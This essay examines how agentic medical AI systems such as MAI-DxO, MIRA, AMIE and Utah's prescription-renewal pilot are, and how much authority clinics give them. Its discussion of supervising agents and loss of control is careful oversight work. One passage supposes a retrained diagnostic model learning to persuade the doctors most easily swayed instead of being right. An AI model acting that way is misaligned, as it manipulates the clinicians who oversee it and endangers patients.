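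MAI-DxO most resembles a general agent in how it pursues its goal. It forms a plan, looks for evidence against it and revises it when a result is unexpected. It also selects tests, such as one for scurvy, without being told which to order. A general agent repairing a computer program works in much the same way and may use the same underlying model.

The length of the task is hard to grade. The transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case has only 14 messages, including the gatekeeper's, but Microsoft did not test whether the panel could keep going for longer. Other researchers have started to test longer tasks. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, lists two examples in its supplement. One is PhysicianBench, a benchmark of 100 long tasks in simulated health records, which take an average of 27 tool calls (requests to outside software) each. The other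 is a study in which a Google system managed patients over several visits. Following a patient for months is good medicine, but it also gives a system a longer period over which to plan.

MAI-DxO can take only three types of action, but it writes its questions and test orders in its own words, so its orders are not limited to a fixed list. In SDBench, another language model converts each order into standard billing codes, which the software uses to estimate the price. This works for more than 98% of orders. For the rest, a language model estimates the price, and the case continues.

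A hospital could close the gap for tests by accepting only those in its catalogue. Questions are harder to restrict, because a useful question, such as "Have you swallowed any hand sanitiser?", may be one that nobody thought to list.

Side effects are the largest difference between the benchmark and a clinic. A biopsy in SDBench costs virtual money, but a real one can cause bleeding or infection. Connecting MAI-DxO to a clinic's ordering system would give its choices physical consequences, even if the model behind it stayed the same.

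Memory between cases matters because an agent without it has great difficulty pursuing an aim beyond one patient. Nori and colleagues describe no store of notes that MAI-DxO carries from case to case, and its weights don't change. This is a medical disadvantage, because a doctor who misses scurvy once will probably remember it. A developer might reasonably add memory so that the system could learn from past cases, which would raise its grade on this dimension.

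The most accurate version in the preprint used more computing power because the researchers chose to run several panels in parallel. The panel cannot launch another copy of itself. The budget in some versions only limits spending. The system can cancel a test after seeing its price, but it holds no money and cannot move the savings elsewhere.

MAI-DxO is therefore an agent, but it operates in a limited environment. The software around the model sets those limits, so a hospital should assess how far the version it is buying acts as an agent, and reassess it whenever the supplier adds a tool, memory or a connection.

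### A medical agent with 11 tools

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that goes considerably further. MIRA works inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of a hospital's electronic record system. It takes a history by chatting with a simulated patient, orders and reads tests, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and admits the patient. It runs on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older reasoning model o1-preview, both much weaker than GPT-5.

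In a typical case of appendicitis, MIRA takes the history, writes a plan, requests physical examination findings and orders blood tests, then a scan. It starts medication, looks up the right operation and requests it, adjusts the drugs around the operation and recommends admission. Each step depends on the previous ones. MAI-DxO's task would have ended with the diagnosis.

MIRA has 11 tools and more than 85,000 options. Most options are procedures in standard catalogues, and the rest include 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests and 176 tests for microbes. Ferber and colleagues enforce the limits on tests with token masking. Whenever the model has to pick from a list, the software blocks any text fragment that would lead to an item not on the list, so the model cannot order a blood test that doesn't exist, however a user words the request.

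A long list of options can restrict a system more tightly than a short one. MIRA has tens of thousands of choices, but software can check most of them before they are carried out. MAI-DxO has only three, but two accept free text. An assessor should consider what the software would reject as well as how many actions it allows.

Masking guarantees that an order is valid, but not that it suits the patient. A physician who checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients found 15 with the wrong route of administration, such as a tablet where the patient needed an injection. All 15 would have passed a check of whether the route exists.

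Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA on 574 past emergency cases from the Boston hospital whose records Microsoft also used. On the 311 cases that physicians also attempted, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians. The cases covered only eight diseases, all fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of its accuracy on rare ones. MIRA requested about half of the blood tests that the hospital had run, while the physicians requested 28%. This extra information probably explains part of MIRA's lead.

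In a separate experiment, MIRA had to decide whether to admit patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. It admitted all 38 who needed a bed and nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Erring toward admission is sensible, but in a real hospital those nine patients would occupy beds that others might need, an effect that a diagnosis alone does not have.

In the peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), one referee wrote that the evidence in an earlier draft did not support its claim that MIRA was "fully autonomous". The referee objected that the simulated hospital ignored delays and shortages and returned no result for any test the real patient had not had. Another referee doubted that anyone would sell the system as a replacement for the whole process, and thought its separate parts for ordering drugs and tests were more useful.

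These criticisms concern MIRA's ability to cope with a real hospital. MIRA has more freedom of action than MAI-DxO because it chooses treatments as well as tests. It still scores low on the last two dimensions. It cannot change itself, and Ferber and colleagues do not describe it retaining anything from one patient to the next.

MIRA's grade could change fastest on side effects. It sends its requests in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), the standard format hospitals use to exchange records. The researchers chose FHIR so that the agent could eventually connect to real hospital systems. They expect hospitals to begin with narrower tasks under a physician's review, but an order would have the same format in a real hospital as in the sandbox.

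Developers can also reduce the range of actions a diagnostic system can take. A later paper, *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, adapts MIRA's design to run entirely on local computers. It leaves out the connection to health records so as to study diagnostic reasoning. The range of actions and the quality of the reasoning are separate design choices, so a hospital can ask for good reasoning without a wide range of actions.

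### Whether diagnosis needs the system to choose

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that advanced AI could be a tool, much like a map application that proposes a route and leaves the driving to a person. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that tools face steady pressure to become agents, for two reasons.

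Organisations that let the system act will tend to outperform those that don't, because a person who has to approve each step slows the system down and adds cost. A system that chooses what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run will also learn more than one that only receives what people give it.

Diagnosis is a good test of the second argument because it consists mostly of choosing what to find out. In the worked example, a doctor who orders no tests is wrong 40% of the time. A doctor who orders both tests for every patient is wrong 10% of the time, at a cost of $600 per patient. Ordering the second test only after a positive first result leads to the same diagnoses for an average of $444. Choosing tests step by step therefore lowers the cost, while all of the improvement in accuracy comes from the information the tests provide.

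A small experiment in the preprint supports the same conclusion. MAI-DxO normally asks several questions or orders several tests in each turn. When Nori and colleagues limited it to one at a time, so that it could react to every answer, its accuracy on the 56 most recent cases stayed at 83.9%, while the average cost fell by about a fifth, from $5,084 to $3,991. On a fixed budget, such savings could pay for more tests and raise accuracy.

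Branwen is therefore right that a good diagnostic system has to choose, but that doesn't mean the system has to carry out its choices. A system that only recommends the next test could reach the same diagnosis, because the calculation gives the same result whether software or a doctor places the order.

The burden of human approval depends on the action. A doctor who had to approve all 15 questions in the transcript before the patient saw them would soon give up, and the questions are nearly harmless. Approving three tests takes perhaps a minute, far less time than arranging and analysing a biopsy. The economic pressure to skip approval for tests and treatments is therefore weaker than in fields such as share trading, where a one-second delay can cost money. The pressure is strongest where there is no doctor to approve actions, which is also where Microsoft expects the system to be most valuable.

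Branwen's point about learning also has some support. DxDirector, the small model trained to conduct a diagnosis from start to finish, beat much larger medical models. A version of MAI-DxO that learned from the outcomes of its own cases would plausibly improve too, which would give its makers good reason to add a memory.

The pressure to add tools to a diagnostic system is likely to be gradual, because each new tool has a sensible medical purpose. The system would do better if it could read old records, search the literature, telephone a pharmacy or chase an overdue result. Ferber and colleagues, for example, gave MIRA a tool for reading a patient's earlier records, but only in cases of pancreatic cancer, where the diagnosis often depended on previous scans and biopsies. That decision was reasonable, and many later additions might be too. A medical system could therefore acquire most of the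 abilities of a general agent without anyone deciding to build one.

### Whether limited choices lead to unlimited aims

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. He described a large collection of services, each performing a defined task with limited time and resources. Some might act as agents, but their aims would end with the task. He also separated learning from competence, since a system can learn during development and then do its work without learning more.

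MAI-DxO fits this description well. It works on one case with fixed weights, spends a limited amount and then stops. Its structure also shows why an agent with limited actions and time does not automatically develop unlimited aims, despite the common worry that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. In the formal account, every further step has a cost, so the best policy ends the case as soon as no test is worth ordering. None of the three actions would get the system more computing power or stop anyone from switching it off.

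The argument is weaker for the underlying model. The goal of reaching the right diagnosis cheaply is in the orchestrator's instructions, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a vast range of other tasks, and the instructions do not remove whatever tendencies that training produced. MAI-DxO is a general model instructed to behave like a bounded service in Drexler's sense, which would be bounded by its design. In practice, the closed list of actions protects a hospital better than the stated goal does, because the list limits what the model can do even if it pursues a different goal.

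A diagnostic system's aims could also widen if a hospital changed how it trained the system. Suppose the hospital retrained the model every month to agree with the final diagnoses in its records. Doctors see the model's suggestions, and some will record them as the diagnosis, so training would reward persuasive suggestions as well as correct ones. If the model also remembered individual doctors, it could learn which were easiest to persuade. It could then come to aim at persuading doctors, even though nobody had given it that aim and all its actions were still on the approved list.

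MAI-DxO can't currently develop in this way because it doesn't learn from its cases. The example shows why memory and learning deserve as much attention as the number of tools. One precaution is to train and score the system against something its suggestions cannot influence, such as a biopsy result or a diagnosis from doctors who have not seen its answer.

Drexler's services can also be combined. A hospital might connect a triage service to a diagnostic one, then to software that orders tests, schedules operations and allocates beds. Each would have a narrow task, but together they could take a patient from arrival to surgery with few human decisions in between. The separate parts are easier to inspect than a single large agent would be, but somebody also has to inspect the combined system, which grading each product separately does not do.

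### Separating knowledge from choice

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to go further than Drexler and build AI that is not an agent at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories that explain what has been observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express uncertainty as probabilities. The system would be designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. The paper suggests using it for scientific research and as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action is dangerous.

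Diagnosis suits this proposal unusually well because the formal account already separates knowledge from choice. In the worked example, the knowledge consists of the probabilities of A and B and the test's sensitivity and specificity. A system without goals could supply these numbers by answering questions such as "How likely is a positive result if the patient has B?" Combined with prices and losses that doctors have written down, they determine the choice of test by simple arithmetic.

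The combination would still be an agent if it ordered tests itself, but its aim would be written in a table that a hospital could read and change. If it ordered too many biopsies, doctors could see whether the probabilities were wrong or the assumed harm from a biopsy was too low. Doctors can't check MAI-DxO this way, because a single model produces both the ranking and the choice of test in one debate. The transcript gives reasons for each decision, but a language model's stated reasons are not always what produced its answer.

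Good probabilities are hard to get. The older diagnostic programs had this structure and needed experts to supply the numbers. A language model can produce them at once, but they may be badly wrong, which leads to the wrong test. If the true probability of B were 0.1 and the model's estimate were 0.4, the calculation would favor a test that could not help.

The scurvy case shows another limit, which is that a person or a system must first propose the possible diseases. Bengio and colleagues assign this job to the part of a Scientist AI that produces theories, which would have to think of scurvy when a patient keeps falling over. This takes wide knowledge but no goals, so in principle a Scientist AI could do it. No such system yet exists at a scale that could be tested on the journal cases, and a language model used in its place would keep whatever it had learned in its own training.

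Bengio's proposal would also leave the misuse problem where it was, since a system without goals can still answer a dangerous question.

A developer could still test the main idea with existing models by comparing two versions of the system. One would be MAI-DxO as it is. In the other, the same model would only propose diseases and estimate their probabilities, and a short, readable program would choose each test and decide when to stop. If the second version did about as well, hospitals could have a diagnostic system whose aims they could inspect. If it did much worse, the debate among MAI-DxO's virtual doctors would be contributing something that the program lacks. Researchers could also check the model's probabilities, for example by seeing whether diagnoses it rates at 60% are right about 60% of the time.

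## Checking what authority the system receives in clinics

A hospital could use the same diagnostic system as an adviser, as an assistant that prepares orders for a doctor to sign, or as a service that acts alone. The software would be equally agentic in each role, but the more authority it had, the less chance a doctor would have to catch a mistake before it affected the patient. In the planned hospital evaluation of MAI-DxO, the system will have no control over treatment. Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, has interviewed real patients while a doctor watched. Utah's prescription pilot would give software the most authority of the three, eventually letting it renew some prescriptions without a doctor.

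### Three levels of authority

| Level | Clinical example | Who can stop the action? | How long do they have? | Do they see enough to disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Suggests a vitamin C test for a patient who keeps falling | The doctor, by not ordering it | As long as the doctor likes | Usually, if the doctor has seen the patient and the system gives its reasons |
| Draft for approval | Prepares a biopsy order for a doctor to sign | The doctor who signs | In theory unlimited, in a busy clinic perhaps seconds | Only if the draft shows the evidence against the biopsy too |
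| Act alone | Renews a blood pressure drug and sends the prescription to a pharmacy | A supervisor, the pharmacist or the patient | Until the patient takes the drug | Often not, because the pharmacist sees the prescription without the conversation behind it |

A reviewer should fill in such a table for each action, because one system can have different levels of authority for different actions. A chatbot that can only suggest a diagnosis may still be allowed to send that suggestion to a patient before a doctor reads it.

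Oversight of medical chatbots already varies widely. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compares several arrangements. The French company Alan has a physician rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. That is quick enough to correct most bad advice, but possibly too slow for a patient with chest pain who has been told to rest. Staff who monitor Therabot, a mental health chatbot, contact the patient after an inappropriate reply, so they can limit the harm but can't block the reply.

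### MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess

Microsoft's planned evaluation at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston leaves treatment entirely to the doctors. Patients will go through the usual triage, consultation, tests, treatment and discharge decision, according to Inc. Russia. Those who consent will also receive MAI-DxO's recommendations, which researchers will compare with the doctors' decisions. Microsoft had announced the study but had not reported any results when Libnanews described it in November 2026.

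Letting patients' care continue regardless of the system's recommendations is a sensible way to begin, because a wrong recommendation should then do little harm. The system could still end up advising doctors if patients see its recommendations, because some patients will mention them and the doctors' decisions will no longer be independent of the system. Readers of the results will need to know who saw each recommendation and when.

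Unless the hospital performs extra tests, the study will be better at checking MAI-DxO's early suggestions than its whole sequence of choices, because the system may request tests that the doctors do not order. In Microsoft's benchmark, the gatekeeper would have invented plausible results for them, but nobody can do that for a real patient. The study also can't show that patients do better with the system, since the doctors will not be treating them on its advice.

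### AMIE in urgent-care visits

Google has already tested a diagnostic chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), on patients at the same hospital. AMIE interviewed people who had booked urgent appointments at one of the hospital's primary care practices between April and November 2025. Brodeur and colleagues described the design in detail in a March 2026 preprint, and The Lancet published the results on 8 October 2026.

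Clinic staff first ruled out anyone who needed emergency care. Each patient then typed answers to AMIE's questions from home, up to five days before the appointment. AMIE revised its list of possible diseases as the answers came in, much as MAI-DxO does, then told the patient about possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

A physician watched every patient's conversation with AMIE live through screen sharing. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was in danger, if the AI caused serious distress or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different doctor, who was given the transcript and a summary beforehand, then saw the patient. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, but the researchers withheld it from both the patient and the doctor.

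AMIE therefore conversed with patients without anyone approving its messages before they read them. It had only an advisory role in diagnosis and no role in treatment.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 also attended their appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they noted one invented statement and gave clinical clarifications in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Even if one conversation in 33 needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The result is encouraging, but it is compatible with a stoppage rate that would matter a great deal in a clinic with thousands of patients.

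Eight weeks later, a panel established the patients' eventual diagnoses from their records. AMIE had included the eventual diagnosis among its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and at the top in 56%. Independent physicians, who were not told which plans came from AMIE, found no significant difference between its plans and the doctors' in safety or appropriateness, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Libnanews' *AMIE* points out that AMIE was at a disadvantage because it had neither a physical examination nor the full medical record.

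The AI only gave advice, but this still influenced care. The doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments, and for 16 of those they said they had no chance to read the AI's report. For the other 44, they said the report helped them prepare in 33 cases and probably or definitely changed what they did in 25. One clinician feared that a mention of lymphoma had made a patient anxious. A hospital that counts a doctor's later review as a safeguard should check how often doctors have read the material.

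Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. The study also excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Because it had no comparison group, it can't show that AMIE helped patients or doctors. It also provides little evidence of how the chatbot would behave without a supervisor.

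AMIE is another medical product built on a general model. It ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no medical fine-tuning. After 50 conversations, the team switched to a lighter model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because responses were slow. They expected it to perform almost as well. The safety record therefore combines two models, with about 50 conversations each. A hospital that buys such a product should require the supplier to ask before making a similar change.

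### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by allowing a start-up, Doctronic, to automate prescription renewals. A patient selects a drug that a clinician has already prescribed and answers questions about it. The software then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. At launch, the pilot covered 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

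Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software would handle that class alone. Even 250 renewals without an error would not rule out a serious error rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. That rate might be acceptable for a drug with mild side effects, but the state would want doctors to review many more renewals for a drug that can damage the kidneys.

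TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports state data from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before accepting the other 9%. Those 9% were about 65 of every 1,000 requests. Many of them were probably harmless, but without a reviewer all of them would have gone to the pharmacy.

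The software also erred on the side of caution. Physicians considered 31% of its referrals unnecessary, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, though the office would like to reduce it in the long term.

The 91% figure comes from reviewers who judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered, so they could not respond to a symptom it had failed to ask about. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription. A clinician would consider whether the drug was the cause. To test for such omissions, the state could have physicians interview a random sample of patients without first seeing the software's questions.

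In April the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the software could not change treatment, start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot halted. Renewals were continuing in October, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026).

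Utah's published results cover only software that drafts for reviewers to approve. The state plans to give the software more authority than that, and the results don't measure how patients fare once reviewers stop checking the drafts.

### ARPA-H's cardiovascular agents

The most ambitious plan comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds high-risk medical research. In January 2026 it announced ADVOCATE, a programme to develop AI agents that care for people with cardiovascular disease around the clock and to seek Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorisation for them. It also includes a second agent to supervise the one that deals with patients. ADVOCATE is a development programme, so its aims are not evidence that such care is safe.

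A supervising agent gives software the power to stop another system's actions. It can watch every patient at once, which no doctor can, but it may share the blind spots of the system it watches, especially if both run on the same general model. Google DeepMind's experimental "AI co-clinician" uses a similar arrangement, in which one agent talks to the patient while another checks that it stays within safe limits. In simulated visits, experienced doctors were still better than the system at spotting critical warning signs, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. Evaluators should therefore plant dangerous mistakes in the first agent's work and measure how many the supervising agent catches, and how quickly.

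### Why authority tends to grow

The main pressure to reduce supervision is that it uses the physician time AI is meant to save. AMIE's study needed one physician to watch each conversation and another to see the patient, so it took more physician time than an ordinary visit. Utah's pilot saves little physician time as long as a doctor reviews every renewal. Most of the financial benefit comes from removing the physician supervision that made the tests reassuring.

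Cost and a shortage of clinicians strengthen the case for removing doctors from prescription renewals. Margaret Busse, who runs the Utah department responsible for the pilot, points to rising costs and overstretched clinicians, particularly in rural areas. Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal, and its founders were discussing similar arrangements with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Waiting for a doctor can also harm patients who run out of medicine in the meantime, and a careful assessment has to count that harm as well as the harm from mistaken renewals.

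Approval can also become a habit, which gives a system more authority without any change to its permissions. Doctors who see a long run of good suggestions have less reason to examine the next one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by showing 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The study took place under laboratory conditions, but the drop among experts suggests that training alone won't solve the problem.

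Mistakes in medical drafts are common enough for this to matter. Reviewers considered 7% of a language model's draft replies to patients unsafe to send unedited, according to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*. At that rate, a doctor who reviewed 50 drafts a day would have to catch three or four unsafe ones.

Long use of a system may also weaken the skill its reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that grants a system more authority may gradually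 lose the ability to take that authority back.

Doctors can still benefit from AI advice. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 92 physicians in which those with a chatbot made better decisions about managing five hypothetical patients. But even if advice improves care on average, it can mislead doctors when it is wrong. A hospital can test whether doctors are approving drafts without checking them by inserting a few clearly wrong drafts into a training version of the system and counting how many doctors sign them. A high agreement rate isn't enough to tell, because it could result from excellent software or from doctors not reading the drafts.

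### What holds authority back

Device regulation is the most formal restraint, and American law treats advice more leniently than action. Since 2016 the law has exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not rely mainly on them. That condition is much like asking whether a doctor sees enough to disagree. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly or analyses medical images. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance and said it would generally not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

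The FDA has also been relaxed about Utah's pilot. In January it declined to comment and described the matter as outside its remit. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Declining to intervene isn't approval, so a hospital shouldn't treat the pilot as proof that the FDA has found the product safe.

European law is stricter about software that only advises doctors. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs certification by an independent body, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies such software as high-risk and requires that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. It also mentions the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The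 Act's requirements do not yet apply to medical devices, so for now a European buyer has to ask for evidence that staff can oversee the software in this way.

Liability restrains hospitals as well as developers. A doctor who signs a bad order can expect to be held responsible, but responsibility is less clear when software acts alone. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician. But Michelle Mello of Stanford argues that Doctronic's contract with Utah is unclear about who is accountable if an error injures a patient. She also warns that a supplier may make large changes to an accepted product without the scrutiny the product first received.

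Licensing is the most direct barrier, because the law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but officials can waive the requirements. Utah did so for the pilot, and its licensing board could only object afterwards. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has proposed a licensing framework for AI, which would at least replace one-off waivers with a known standard.

### What medical approval leaves out

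Medical regulators assess whether a product is safe and effective for patients when used as intended. For a diagnostic system, they look for missed diseases, unnecessary biopsies and faulty software. They don't assess whether the underlying model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, so a product can pass medical review even if nobody has tested its model for biological misuse.

Approval also provides little evidence about the risk of losing control of the system. Reviewers may check a product's cybersecurity and off switch, which helps, but they assess a defined medical function and are unlikely to examine how the model would behave with new tools or a different goal. EU rules for the most capable general models cover wider dangers, but they apply to the model's developer and are not part of the medical assessment. Microsoft's own framework can also fail to cover this risk when the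 company deploys another developer's model unchanged. A hospital therefore needs evidence about loss of control in addition to the medical product's certificate.

### Why medicine may still be a good place to start

Medicine has institutions for increasing an AI system's authority in steps, while nobody has to follow a comparable process before connecting a general agent to a company's email. This difference may be the best argument for Suleyman's choice of field. Before the researchers tested AMIE with patients, for example, an ethics committee approved the study and they publicly registered their plan. After the first ten patients, they paused recruitment until staff had reviewed all the data, including every transcript.

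Medicine also has ways to learn from failure. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and clinicians can lose their licences. Researchers can check patients' records months later, as they did for AMIE. Developers of general agents also publish tests and incident reports, but a firm whose agent deletes the wrong files usually has no professional body to answer to and no registry for recording the error.

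These institutions work best when the harm is visible and someone is looking for it. An incident reporting system will catch a prescription that puts a patient in hospital much sooner than a chatbot that slightly delays hundreds of diagnoses. To find the less visible harm, a hospital can check the outcomes of a random sample of patients, including people the system reassured and sent home. It can also repeat the AMIE team's pause each time it gives a system more authority, and include the next group of patients only after staff have reviewed what happened to the last one.
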